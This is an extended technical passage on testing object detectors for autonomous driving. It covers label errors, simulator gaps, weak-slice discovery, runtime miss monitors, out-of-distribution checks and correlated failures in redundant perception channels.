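| KITTI | 41.5% | 11.6% | 2.4% |
| Cityscapes | 11.1% | 3.8% | 3.6% |

The KITTI figure exaggerates the annotators' mistakes. They had marked some regions of the images "don't care" and deliberately left the objects there unlabelled, but the experts counted those as missing too. Most of the other missing objects were small, partly hidden or in dense groups. The last column includes only objects at least 40 pixels tall with at least 80% confidence in their class, and its numbers are much lower.

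Small objects can still be important, though. In an image 1,240 pixels wide that covers 80 degrees, a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall appears 40 pixels tall at a distance of about 31 metres. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers that distance in a little over two seconds. Even the new labels omit between 4% and 12% of the objects, so a test against them can't establish a true miss rate of 1%.

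Penquitt and colleagues also scored six detectors against both sets of labels. On KITTI, YOLOv8-L's average precision fell from 74.7 to 26.7 out of 100. Grounding DINO, which accepts any class name as text and had no special training on KITTI, rose from 29.2 to 39.4, probably because many of the detections first counted as false alarms were real objects. The most likely explanation for the contrast is that detectors trained on KITTI learn to ignore the kinds of objects its annotators left out, which raises their scores on the original test labels because those leave out the same kinds of objects. On the other three collections, the scores changed by less than ten points and the ranking of the detectors stayed much the same.

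Software for finding label errors helps only partly. The best method Penquitt and colleagues tested takes detections with no matching label and ranks them by the detector's confidence. At its best setting, it found between 44% and 62% of the errors, depending on the dataset, and between 28% and 57% of its suggestions were right. Because it relies on the detector, an object missing from both the labels and the detections will not reach a human reviewer.

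### Labels made by machines

Labelling by hand is slow and expensive, and developers increasingly leave it to large general-purpose models. *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* (2025) describes machine-made labels that can directly replace human ones in training because they use the same format. *Robust Object Detection with Pseudo Labels from VLMs using Per-Object Co-teaching* (2025) labels driving images with OWLv2, a model that finds objects from text descriptions. It warns that such models can make inaccurate detections, "especially in edge cases", so it trains two detectors together and has them disregard doubtful labels. This can remove wrong labels but can't add labels for objects that OWLv2 missed.

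If the labelling model cannot detect red cars and labels both the training and test images, the new detector never learns to detect red cars and the test never records a miss. The test is circular, so the developer gets an excellent score despite the fault. This circularity is harder to notice when a detector only corrects existing labels, as in *Pseudo-Labeling Driven Refinement of Benchmark Object Detection Datasets* (2025), though in that case a human expert reviewed the original labels first.

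Human review provides an independent check only if the machine's labels don't influence the reviewers. Penquitt and colleagues compared how people classified objects with and without a suggested class. Suggesting a class raised agreement with it by 16.8 percentage points for kitchen objects in COCO and by 6.1 points in Cityscapes, but had no effect in KITTI. They didn't test whether people also overlook objects that a machine has left unmarked, but it would be prudent to have reviewers mark a sample of images before they see the machine's labels.

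### Simulators that leave out the same objects

A simulator has perfect ground truth for everything in it, but it contains only the object classes that somebody thought to include, so a simulated test can't reveal blindness to any other class. In *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, practitioners noted that simplified simulations may omit objects or effects that matter in real operation, and they considered perception especially hard to test this way. A simulator good enough for testing a car's route planning may be unsuitable for testing its perception.

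A simulator can represent an object inaccurately even when its class is in the library. If the simulator gives every car the same reflective paint, a simulated lidar receives strong echoes from a black car that would return almost none on a real road, so the system passes a test it would fail there. A detector can also miss a simulated pedestrian only because the rendering is poor. This wastes some time, but someone will usually look at the image and notice the problem.

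*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) defines the gap as the difference between anything obtained from a simulation and its real counterpart, and points out that it can affect both the verdict of a single test and the judgement that there has been enough testing. There are some measurements:

- *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found that camera input from a purely simulated set-up matched real input poorly. Mixed reality, which combines real and virtual elements, came closer for both camera and lidar. The typical distance to an obstacle was only 40 to 120 centimetres, so the result may not carry over to a car at 50 metres.
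- *DriveE2E* (2025) compared the detection of vehicles in simulated and real data. Performance dropped, mostly because of differences in the sensor data and less because of differences in the surroundings. Similar drops occur between real datasets from cars with different sensors, so even real recordings are an imperfect test if they come from another car.
- *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) recreated 53 rendered scenes inside a real vehicle. The software's results on the rendered and real versions agreed in 89% of the comparisons.

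An agreement of 89% is encouraging, but the simulation could still miss real failures, because the figure combines cases where the software was right both times with cases where it was wrong both times. If software failed on 5.5% of the rendered scenes and on a completely different 5.5% of the real ones, the agreement would also be 89%, and the simulation would have predicted none of the real failures.

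A better check is to pair real scenes with simulated copies and compare the misses for each class. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) uses such pairs. Its simulated images follow the camera's path through the KITTI recordings frame by frame, and the perception software stays the same. The three programs it examines estimate the steering angle, the drivable area and the lane lines, so the comparison doesn't cover missed objects, but a developer could extend it to them. If a detector misses six of 60 real red cars and none of their 60 simulated copies, the simulator doesn't reproduce the fault, and 300 simulated trials without a miss are little evidence that the detector reliably finds real red cars.

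### Searching for weak slices

A slice is a part of the data that someone can describe, such as pedestrians in dark clothing at night. Slice discovery searches the results of a test for slices where the detector does badly, and so can suggest classes that belong on the developer's list. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, describe a method called the Systematic Weakness Detector, which works as follows for pedestrians:

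1. Experts choose the attributes to examine, such as age, clothing colour and whether the image is blurred.
2. The program cuts every labelled pedestrian out of the test images and drops the smallest ones, whose attributes are hard to make out.
3. CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, chooses a value for each attribute, for example "dark clothing". The result is a table with one row per pedestrian, to which the program adds whether the detector found them.
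4. People check 60 examples of each value to estimate how often CLIP is right.
5. A search program goes through every value and every pair of values. It ranks the slices by how far their error rate exceeds the average, with a penalty for small slices.
6. The program corrects the error rates for CLIP's mistakes, repeats the search and merges the two rankings.

The correction is needed because wrong descriptions dilute a weak slice. Suppose a detector has trouble with hats. If many of the people whom CLIP describes as wearing a hat are bareheaded, the error rate of this group is lower than that of people who really wear hats. Let E(hat) be the error rate among people described as wearing a hat, and P(hat) the proportion of these descriptions that are right, and define E(none) and P(none) in the same way for people described as bareheaded. Then

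true error rate with a hat = [E(hat) × P(none) − E(none) × (1 − P(hat))] ÷ [P(hat) + P(none) − 1]

If CLIP correctly identifies 60% of hats and 98% of bare heads, and the error rates are 33% and 4%, the corrected rate is (0.323 − 0.016) ÷ 0.58, or 53%. When the divisor is close to zero, CLIP's descriptions carry almost no information about hats, and the program discards the slice.

The formula assumes that the detector is no more likely to fail on people whom CLIP describes wrongly than on people it describes correctly. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that this is not always true. Deep shade, for instance, could confuse both models. The researchers worked out extra terms to correct for this but left them out in practice because estimating them takes too much human effort.

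They tested the method on 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces, for which human descriptions already existed. The image classifier under test should have answered "person" every time and did so for 94.4% of the photographs. The method's seven weakest slices all involved hats and included the six weakest according to the human descriptions. For women in hats, the estimated error rate was 38% before the correction and 61% after it, while the true rate was 69%. The correction can also overshoot, as it did for people with a hat and no beard, where it gave 69% and the true rate was 51%.

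The results for pedestrians are less certain, because there were no human descriptions to check most of them against. One detector failed on about 6% of pedestrians overall and, after the correction, on 22% of those who were partly hidden in a sharp image. It is plausible that partly hidden people are harder to detect, and the information about what was hidden came with the dataset. But only 48% of the images that CLIP classified as sharp in this dataset were actually sharp. The formula also divides by 0.19, which magnifies any mistake about fivefold.

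Another model, which marks pedestrians pixel by pixel, failed on 1.5% of them overall and on an estimated 10.5% of adults with dark skin. CLIP's description "dark skin" was right 55% of the time there, so some people in this group may just have been in shadow. For a third model, on railway images, the method reported an error rate of 100% for young people with dark skin. Gannamaneni and colleagues also list the gap between this rate and the average, which implies that the formula produced an impossible 110%. Such results justify collecting more images of the group and testing it directly, as with any other named class, but the percentages are not very reliable.

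### Searching object by object

Fixed attributes can't easily describe a problem that depends on the relation between two objects, such as a bicycle half hidden behind its rider. Several newer methods therefore start from individual detection errors and their surroundings.

*VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) takes two image crops for each missed object or false alarm, one of the item itself and one of a region twice its size. A neural network turns both crops into lists of numbers, and the program groups errors with similar lists. Language models then describe what the errors in each group have in common. For a car detector, one group of errors came from an airport and another involved motorcycles.

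*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead starts with descriptions of possible weaknesses, which a language model suggests partly from general knowledge and partly from captions of the test images. A second model scores how well each object fits each description, and the program keeps a description only if errors become more frequent as the fit improves. It rejected "very distant cars", for example, because the errors followed no consistent trend.

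Experts defined 21 kinds of detector weakness for the benchmark. On average, 73% of the ten objects that the method ranked highest for a weakness belonged to it, compared with 63% for the best earlier method. For missed objects alone, the figures were 79% and 72%. The findings also helped with repairs. Giving more weight to bicycles behind people during retraining raised a detector's average precision for bicycles to 33.6, compared with 28.6 for ordinary retraining on bicycle images.

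However, Zhang and colleagues replaced the detectors' output with the correct answers for all errors in the benchmark that fell outside the defined weaknesses. The scores therefore measure how well the method recovers weaknesses that experts had already found, but not how many it would find that experts had overlooked.

*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that finds weak slices without using descriptions. It looks for a set of images that have high errors and that a neural network places close together by similarity. In benchmark tests on image classifiers whose weak slice consisted of rare data, 61% of the program's ten highest-ranked images belonged to that slice on average, compared with 53% for the next best method. A person then has to work out what the images have in common.

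### What the searches cannot find

All these methods need a record that the detector was wrong. If the test data contain no red cars, the methods have no errors to group. If the data contain red cars without labels, each miss counts as a correct report of an empty road. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the search can't go beyond what the evaluation data cover, and that a list of automatically generated suggestions may be incomplete. Gannamaneni and colleagues acknowledge the same limits for their attributes, where the method can find a weakness involving hats only because someone included hats as an attribute.

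False alarms can partly compensate for missing labels. If a different detector, trained on different data, keeps detecting objects where there are no labels, some of these detections may be real objects that the annotators missed. Grounding DINO's higher score on the corrected KITTI labels suggests that this happens often. Grouping such false alarms by appearance, as Yan and colleagues do, could reveal a whole unlabelled class, and a person would need to check only a few examples from each group.

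Developers can also search recordings for physical traces that have no label, such as the lidar shadows described earlier. Neither approach finds a kind of object that the test fleet has never driven past. To identify those, developers have to rely on crash reports, other companies' recalls and the imagination of the people who write the list.

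## Detecting missed objects while the system runs

Testing will not find every class of object that a detector misses, and a car on the road has no ground truth to reveal the rest. A monitor can look for side effects of a miss, such as unusual activity inside the detector. But developers often train these monitors on labelled misses, so it is doubtful whether the monitors could flag a class that nobody has labelled.

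### Reading the detector's internal activity

Each layer of a neural network detector produces feature maps, which are grids of numbers showing where in the scene a learned pattern appears. A second, smaller network can use these maps to estimate whether the detector has just missed an object. Training one program to predict another's failures is an older idea than deep learning, as Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021) note in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*.

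*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) describes a monitor of this type for the lidar detector CenterPoint. The monitor reduces each feature map to five numbers: the mean, the standard deviation, the maximum, and the 5th and 95th percentiles. The best version uses 384 feature maps from the early and middle parts of the detector, which gives 1,920 numbers per frame. A small network takes these numbers for four successive frames, covering 1.5 seconds, and outputs the probability that the detector is missing at least one object in the latest frame.

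The training labels come from nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 recorded drives of 20 seconds each. A frame counts as an error if the detector reports nothing of the right class within 3 metres of a labelled road user. The road user must belong to one of eight classes, such as cars, buses and pedestrians, and be at most 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side.

The test set had 6,019 frames, and 918 were errors. TRIM's AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen error frame scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, was 0.704 (guessing gives 0.5). With a single frame instead of four, it was 0.686. The detector's own confidence did worse than guessing, probably because frames with misses tend to contain more objects and therefore have higher top scores.

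The table shows what this means for alarms. The last column follows from the numbers of good and bad frames in the test.

| Error frames flagged | Good frames flagged | False alarms per correct alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 2.7 |
| 80% | 50% | 3.5 |
| 90% | 64% | 4.0 |
| 95% | 76% | 4.4 |

Random alarms would give 5.6 false alarms for every correct one, so the monitor is only modestly better than chance at the settings that catch most errors. Because it needs little computation, Yatbaz and colleagues recommend using it alongside other evidence rather than as a standalone alarm.

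*LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) describes a similar monitor for cameras. It averages each feature map over the whole image, at four depths in the detector, and trains a small network to set the relative weight of each depth. A frame counts as an error if any labelled vehicle or person has no detection of the same class that overlaps it well enough. Keser and Knoll tested the monitor with Faster R-CNN and DETR on the KITTI street scenes and on BDD100K, a larger and more varied set of driving images. The false-alarm shares below are calculated from their published scores.

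| Images | Detector | AUROC | Error frames not flagged | Share of alarms that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Faster R-CNN | 0.842 | 20% | 38% |
| KITTI | DETR | 0.912 | 21% | 2% |
| BDD100K | Faster R-CNN | 0.716 | 3% | 31% |
| BDD100K | DETR | 0.805 | 13% | 11% |

With an AUROC of 0.716, a monitor can only reach the 3% miss rate by also flagging at least a quarter of the good frames. A higher AUROC also doesn't guarantee fewer missed errors. With DETR on KITTI, an older monitor that reads only the last layer had a slightly lower AUROC than LFA but missed fewer error frames, just 6%.

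### When nobody has labelled the class

Suppose a detector never reports red cars. If annotators labelled the red cars in the monitor's training data, each one is a recorded miss, and a monitor like TRIM or LFA can learn from it, but a test that counts misses by class would also have revealed the fault. If the data contain no red cars, the monitor has no example of the activity they cause, and nobody can predict its response. The worst case is data that contain red cars without labels. Every frame in which the detector misses only a red car then counts as "no error", so training makes the monitor less likely to flag missed red cars.

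Neither paper tests an unlabelled class. Some of LFA's false alarms on KITTI involved unlabelled objects, such as distant vehicles, but the detector had found those objects. These false alarms therefore don't show that LFA can reveal an unlabelled object that the detector missed.

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) provides the closest evidence. Its monitor compares the detector's activity with the output of DINO, a general-purpose image model, and rejects an image if the two don't match. The researchers trained the monitor on everyday photographs with labelled people, some of whom the detector had missed. Its AUROC fell from 0.929 on ordinary photographs to 0.803 on unfamiliar kinds of image, including cartoons, sketches, tattoos and scenes in bad weather.

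The practical effect was larger than might be expected from that drop. On ordinary photographs, the detector found 64% of the people overall and 85% of those in images that the monitor accepted. On the unfamiliar images, it found 29% overall and 34% in accepted images, so the monitor was accepting many images in which the detector had missed people. The monitor had learned about people, and it could do worse on a class with no labels at all.

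Some missed objects also produce little detector activity for a monitor to read. A distant car covers so little of the image that even a strong response to it barely changes LFA's averages. TRIM's means and percentiles have the same weakness, and its maximum registers a small object only if that object causes the strongest response anywhere in the feature map. An object that leaves no trace in the sensor data, such as a thin chain that falls between two lidar beams, causes no response, so no monitor that reads only the detector's activity can detect the miss.

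Training can also suppress the useful signal. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) argues that networks learn small weights for features that don't help separate the known classes, and so discard information that would distinguish unknown classes. In TRIM, the early and middle layers worked better than the later ones, which is consistent with this.

A monitor can also judge the conditions instead of the detector's activity. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, learn readable rules that link weather, type of scene, time of day and image quality to a detector's errors. Such rules could warn of a fault that appears mainly in fog, but not of a missed red car on a city street on a clear day if the labelled data showed the detector to be reliable in those conditions.

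### Inputs unlike the training data

Checks for unfamiliar inputs, known as out-of-distribution detection, don't need any recorded misses. They describe the training data statistically and flag whatever lies far from it. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance. The developer runs the training objects through the network and records the activity in one of its last layers as a list of numbers for each object. For each class, the program calculates the average list, μ. It also calculates a matrix Σ, which describes how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. The distance of a new object with the list f is then

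d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

The program calculates this for every class and keeps the smallest value. Dividing by the variation gives more weight to differences in numbers that are usually stable. For example, if a number averages 10 for cars and typically varies by 2, an object with a value of 16 is three typical deviations away, which adds 9 to d² if the numbers vary independently. If the number typically varies by 6, the same value adds only 1.

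Other versions use likelihood, which is how probable the new list is under a bell-shaped distribution fitted to each class. If every class has the same Σ, the logarithm of the likelihood is a constant minus d²/2, so the likelihood is low when the distance is large. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) describes VOS, which fits these distributions to 1,000 examples of each class.

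A runtime check on an object detector usually scores only the objects that the detector has reported. Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) point out in *FindMeIfYouCan* that an object without a box therefore gets no score. In the standard benchmark, one detector trained on driving images reported nothing in 59% of the images from one collection of unfamiliar objects. With VOS, the figure was 54%. The usual metrics leave these images out, so a method can score well even when the detector misses most of the unfamiliar objects.

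Montoya and colleagues built a benchmark that counts the ignored objects. On average, the methods correctly identified about 14% of unknown objects that resembled known classes, such as a fox for a detector that knows dogs. For the least similar objects, the average was between 3% and 9%, depending on the type of method. Less similar objects were harder to find because the detector was less likely to draw boxes around them. Lowering the detector's confidence threshold would produce more boxes to score, but many of the extra ones would contain nothing of interest.

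An unfamiliar object that gets a score can still pass as familiar. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so both produced similar activity.

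Li and colleagues also found that the distance uses many numbers that are irrelevant to the unfamiliar objects. Keeping only the most useful numbers raised the AUROC by more than 10 points out of 100 on average. But choosing them required examples of the unfamiliar objects, and a selection that improved the results on one collection worsened them on others. A developer who doesn't know which class is missing can't make this selection.

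Unfamiliarity also predicts ordinary misses poorly. Zimmermann and colleagues used three checks for unfamiliarity to predict whether a detector had missed a person in an everyday photograph, and got AUROCs between 0.525 and 0.543. Detectors often miss people who are small or partly hidden, and images of such people are not unfamiliar.

For red cars, the result again depends on the training data. If the data contain no red cars, a red car may still produce network activity similar to that of other cars or the background. If the data contain unlabeled red cars, the network has been trained on many of them as part of the background. A check of the whole scene would then score them as familiar, and a check of reported objects would have nothing to score because the detector would not have drawn a box around them.

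Methods for finding road obstacles don't need a box because they score every pixel, as the eight methods compared in AD4AD do. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025) extends this to video, because an unusual region in one frame is likely to appear in the next. Some methods also train on examples of strange objects, and *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) uses artificial ones. Li and colleagues argue that such training doesn't solve the underlying problem, because a network that learns to be uncertain about selected inputs still doesn't learn to recognise everything that is new.

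The benchmarks for these methods mostly test unusual categories of object. According to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of road datasets, the RoadAnomaly dataset covers seven main categories, including animals and unknown types of vehicle. A good score on it is relevant to detecting an overturned truck or a stray cow, but is little evidence that a method would detect missed red cars, which belong to an ordinary category.

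### Checking where an unseen object would matter

A system can also decide where to look again without any sign that something is there. *Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that adds a hypothetical object to the world model and tests whether the car would then act differently. If it would, the system searches that part of the image again at higher resolution. This method also tests places in full view, which is where the missed red car is, whereas Jha and colleagues add their "ghosts" only where something blocks the view.

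The method works as follows:

1. A detector searches a low-resolution copy of the camera image, and the planner chooses an action: keep going, slow down or brake hard.
2. The program places a hypothetical object at each point of a grid on the road ahead and marks the points where it would change the action.
3. It also marks the detected objects on which the current action depends, in case one of them is false or in the wrong place.
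4. A second detector searches the marked parts of the image at higher resolution, and its results replace the earlier ones there.
5. If the new results call for checking other places, the program repeats the process, up to three rounds in total.

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 kilometres per hour and the first search finds an empty road. Ignoring reaction time, stopping for a stationary object d metres ahead requires decelerating at about 96/d metres per second squared. The planner slows down when the required deceleration reaches 1.0 and brakes hard when it reaches 3.5. A stationary object anywhere within the planner's 80-metre range would require at least 1.2, enough to make the planner slow down, so the second detector examines the whole path, including the spot 40 metres ahead where the red car is standing.

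If the first search had found another car at 60 metres, the planner would already be slowing down. Only an object within 28 metres would then change the action to hard braking. To leave a margin, the program also marks points where an object would require at least 60% of the deceleration that triggers the next action. This extends the marked stretch to about 46 metres, so it still includes the red car.

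Pham Cong and colleagues tested the method on three collections of driving images. It chose the same action as a high-resolution search of the whole image in 97.5% to 98.7% of frames, while processing 22% to 27% as many pixels. It also found 41%, 51% and 75% of the objects in the three collections that required braking and that the first search had missed. When they deleted all the relevant detections from the first search, the method still found 93% to 97% of the objects, so it can work even when the first search detects none of them.

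In a driving simulator, the method missed 0.28 necessary braking episodes per run, compared with 0.44 for the low-resolution search alone and 0.33 for the full high-resolution search. The difference from the full search was not statistically significant.

Choosing where to look requires no labels, so it works even for object classes that nobody anticipated. The second detector must then find the object there, and in these experiments both detectors were the same network with the same training, run at different resolutions. The second search can find a car that was too small or blurred in the first, but if the network has learned to treat red cars as background, higher resolution is unlikely to help.

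The mathematical guarantee has the same limit. Pham Cong and colleagues proved that, for certain planners and under idealised conditions, the method leads to the same action as a full high-resolution search, however good or bad that search is. Judging by their figures for the first collection, the full search missed more than half of the relevant objects that the low-resolution search had missed. A second detector with a different sensor or training could do better if it doesn't share the fault.

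### Evidence that arrives late

A detector that misses an object at 60 metres may recognise it at 15. The car may also brake hard or hit something, or a human driver may take over. This evidence can come too late to help in that encounter, but a recording of the preceding seconds can turn it into labelled misses:

1. The car saves its recent sensor data when one of these events occurs.
2. A program takes the object's position at the moment of recognition and works backwards through the frames, correcting for the car's own movement and the object's.
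3. The program or a person checks that nothing was hiding the object in the earlier frames.
4. Each earlier frame in which the object was in view and the detector didn't report it becomes a labelled miss.

Suppose the car is travelling at 50 kilometres per hour and first recognises a parked red car at 15 metres, although the parked car was in clear view from 60 metres. It takes 3.2 seconds to cover those 45 metres, so at ten frames a second the recording provides about 32 labelled misses. They all show the same object, so they count as one trial when estimating a miss rate, but they are useful for retraining the detector or a monitor such as LFA.

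Rahman and colleagues describe an earlier method that finds possible misses without waiting for an event. It flags objects that disappear from later frames, or that only one of two neighbouring cameras detects. A flagged object may not be a miss, because it may really have left the view.

A collision or a takeover gives less information than late recognition. After a collision, the point of contact shows where the object was, but the detector may never have recognised it, so a person has to find it in the recording and label it. After a takeover, a person first has to work out why the driver intervened, and the reason may have had nothing to do with perception.

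A monitor can improve if it keeps learning from new labels after deployment. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) describes such monitors for robot arms. In one example, the gripper's fingers had worn down, which the camera could not see. The updated monitor raised an alarm after 3.5 seconds, while the score of a monitor that had stopped learning peaked at 0.71, just below its threshold of 0.73. The paper presents this as a selected example, not a typical case. Labels are also easier to get for a robot arm than for a car, because each attempt at a task ends in success or failure. When a car drives past an object it has missed, there is usually no such outcome to learn from.

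Hard braking records only some of the late recognitions. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, calculate how hard a car would have to brake because of a missed object. If both speeds are constant until braking begins, the required deceleration is

a = v² ÷ [2 × (R − v × t)]

where v is the speed at which the gap is closing, R is the distance, and t is the reaction time, which they set at 0.3 seconds. For the parked red car, recognition at 15 metres requires 8.9 metres per second squared, which is close to an emergency stop. Recognition at 40 metres requires only 2.7. If the system saves recordings only when the deceleration exceeds 3.5, it will keep nothing when it recognises the red car more than about 32 metres away.

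In one recording that Kaul and colleagues examined, a detector missed a real car in the same lane for about 16 seconds. The required deceleration peaked at 2.4, so a rule based on hard braking would not have caught the miss either. Across the two collections they studied, between 65% and 93% of errors, including false detections, fell below the levels they chose as critical.

Late recognition is a better trigger. The car can save a recording whenever the detector first reports an object at close range in a place that was already in clear view, whether or not the car has to brake. This would also record a red car in the next lane. But it would still miss any class of object that the detector doesn't recognise at any distance.

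A class of objects that the system consistently misses shows up in the logs only when one of them blocks a car. Suppose a fleet encounters one every 100,000 kilometres, and only one in 50 is in the car's path. The logs from passing the other 49 look the same as logs from an empty road. The fleet would record one event every 5 million kilometres on average. After 10 million kilometres, there is still a 14% chance that it has recorded none, and the first event may be a collision.

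## Measuring how far two perception channels fail together

Suppose that a camera channel and a lidar channel each miss one object in 10,000. If they fail independently, both miss the same object once in 100 million. Bloomfield and Rushby use the same figures for a main system and a second system that checks it, and they call multiplying the rates simplistic because it assumes independence. If the lidar instead misses one in ten of the objects that the camera misses, both miss one object in 100,000, which is 1,000 times as often.

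### From two miss rates to a joint miss rate

The exact rule is

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed)

Multiplying the two separate rates replaces the last term with the second channel's ordinary failure rate. That is correct only if a miss by the camera makes a miss by the lidar no more likely. A more general formula uses the correlation between the failures, ρ, which is zero if they are independent and positive if they coincide more often than that:

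P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, apply this formula to language models that check each other's answers, but it holds for any two channels. The two failure rates also limit the result:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ P(both fail) ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

The upper limit is the better channel's failure rate, because the two channels can't fail together more often than the better one fails. If the channels fail 10% and 5% of the time, their joint failure rate is 0.5% if they are independent and can reach 5% if they aren't. The worse channel catches 90% of the better one's misses when the joint rate is 0.5%, and none of them when it is 5%.

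| Correlation ρ | Both fail, with rates of 10% and 5% | Both fail, with rates of 1 in 10,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 1 in 100 million |
| 0.01 | 0.57% | 1 in 990,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 1 in 33,000 |
| Highest possible | 5% | 1 in 10,000 |

A small correlation matters more when failures are rarer. A correlation of 0.01 raises the joint rate by about an eighth in the middle column and about a hundredfold in the last one.

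The joint rate is the system's miss rate only if the system responds whenever either channel reports an object. If it requires both channels to report an object, it misses every object that either channel misses. For independent channels with miss rates of 10% and 5%, the system would then miss 14.5% of objects, more than either channel alone.

A developer can't confirm a joint miss rate of one in 100 million by testing. Reaching 95% confidence would take about 300 million independent trials with no joint misses. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that experiments can't justify the assumption of independence at such low failure rates, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it.

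### Inputs that are hard for every channel

Two teams can work in complete isolation and still produce programs that fail together, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, turned this idea into a model. Each input x has a difficulty θ(x), which is the proportion of all the programs that developers might have written that would fail on it. If two programs come from separate teams, the chance that both fail on this input is θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

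P(both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term on the right is the product of the two failure rates. The variance is never negative, so the true joint failure rate is at least this product, and equals it only if every input is equally difficult.

Suppose that there are only two levels of difficulty. One scene in 1,000 is hard, and a detector has a 10% chance of failing there. In all the other scenes it never fails. Then

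mean of θ = 1/1,000 × 0.1 = 1 in 10,000

mean of θ² = 1/1,000 × 0.1² = 1 in 100,000

Each detector fails once in 10,000 scenes, as in the opening example, but both fail together 1,000 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. If the first detector fails, the scene must be a hard one, so the second has a 10% chance of failing too. Adding a third detector reduces the joint failure rate to one in a million, whereas independence would give one in a trillion. In the worst case, every detector fails in every hard scene, and adding more doesn't reduce the joint failure rate.

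The same reasoning applies to identical hardware. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (1996) gives the example of two pumps in an emergency cooling system. If one fails to start, the conditions are probably bad for pumps of that type, so the other is more likely to fail too. The two vanes that froze within a minute of each other on the Airbus A321 fit this pattern.

Engineers often summarise such dependence with the β-factor, the probability that, when one channel fails, the others have failed from the same cause. Littlewood cites hardware data in which it ranges from 0.07 to 0.4. For two channels that each fail once in 10,000 demands, this gives a joint failure every 25,000 to 140,000 demands. The data are sparse, though, and the factor may change as the channels improve, because testing might mostly remove faults that only one channel has and leave the shared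 ones. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions more alike.

### Channels that differ by design

A developer can try to make the channels fail on different inputs, for instance by using different sensors, training data or types of network. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to this case by giving each input two difficulties, one for each way of building the program:

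P(both fail) = mean of θ(A) × mean of θ(B) + covariance of θ(A) and θ(B)

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both designs, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. A negative covariance makes the joint failure rate lower than it would be if the failures were independent, which a variance cannot do because it is never negative.

Suppose now that the camera and the lidar in the two-difficulty example each have their own hard scenes. For each channel, one scene in 1,000 is hard, and the channel fails in 10% of its hard scenes. The joint failure rate then depends on how much the two sets overlap.

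| Share of the camera's hard scenes that are also hard for the lidar | Both fail |
|---|---|
| All | 1 in 100,000 |
| One in ten | 1 in 1 million |
| One in 1,000, as chance would give | 1 in 100 million |
| None | Never |

Multiplying the rates is correct only in the third row. Littlewood thinks the covariance is unlikely to be negative in practice. Even without negative covariance, two different designs generally do better than two versions of the same design, and the first row is the worst case.

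A second channel whose misses are less correlated with the first's can still be the wrong choice if it is less accurate. Suppose a camera channel misses 5% of objects. If the second channel also misses 5% and the correlation is 0.3, about 1.7% of objects are missed by both. If the second channel misses 20% and the correlation is only 0.1, about 1.9% are missed by both.

These models explain why dependence arises, but they don't predict its size for a particular pair. The difficulty of an input is an average over all the programs that could have been written, and a developer has only two or three. Littlewood warns that their actual result can differ greatly from the average.

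### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether separately written ordinary programs fail independently. Students at two US universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses simulated radar readings to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked separately, all using the same specification, which the researchers had revised after an earlier experiment revealed ambiguities. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all the versions on a million more tests and compared their results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

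The versions were reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of the tests. If the versions had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced about 126 tests in which two or more failed. There were 1,255 such tests, including two in which eight versions failed at once.

The average conceals large differences between pairs. In each pair below, the two programmers attended different universities.

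| Versions | Tests that each failed | Joint failures expected if independent | Actual joint failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 20 | 323 and 936 | 0.3 | 323 |
| 7 and 12 | 71 and 427 | 0.03 | 71 |
| 6 and 22 | 1,149 and 9,656 | 11 | 15 |

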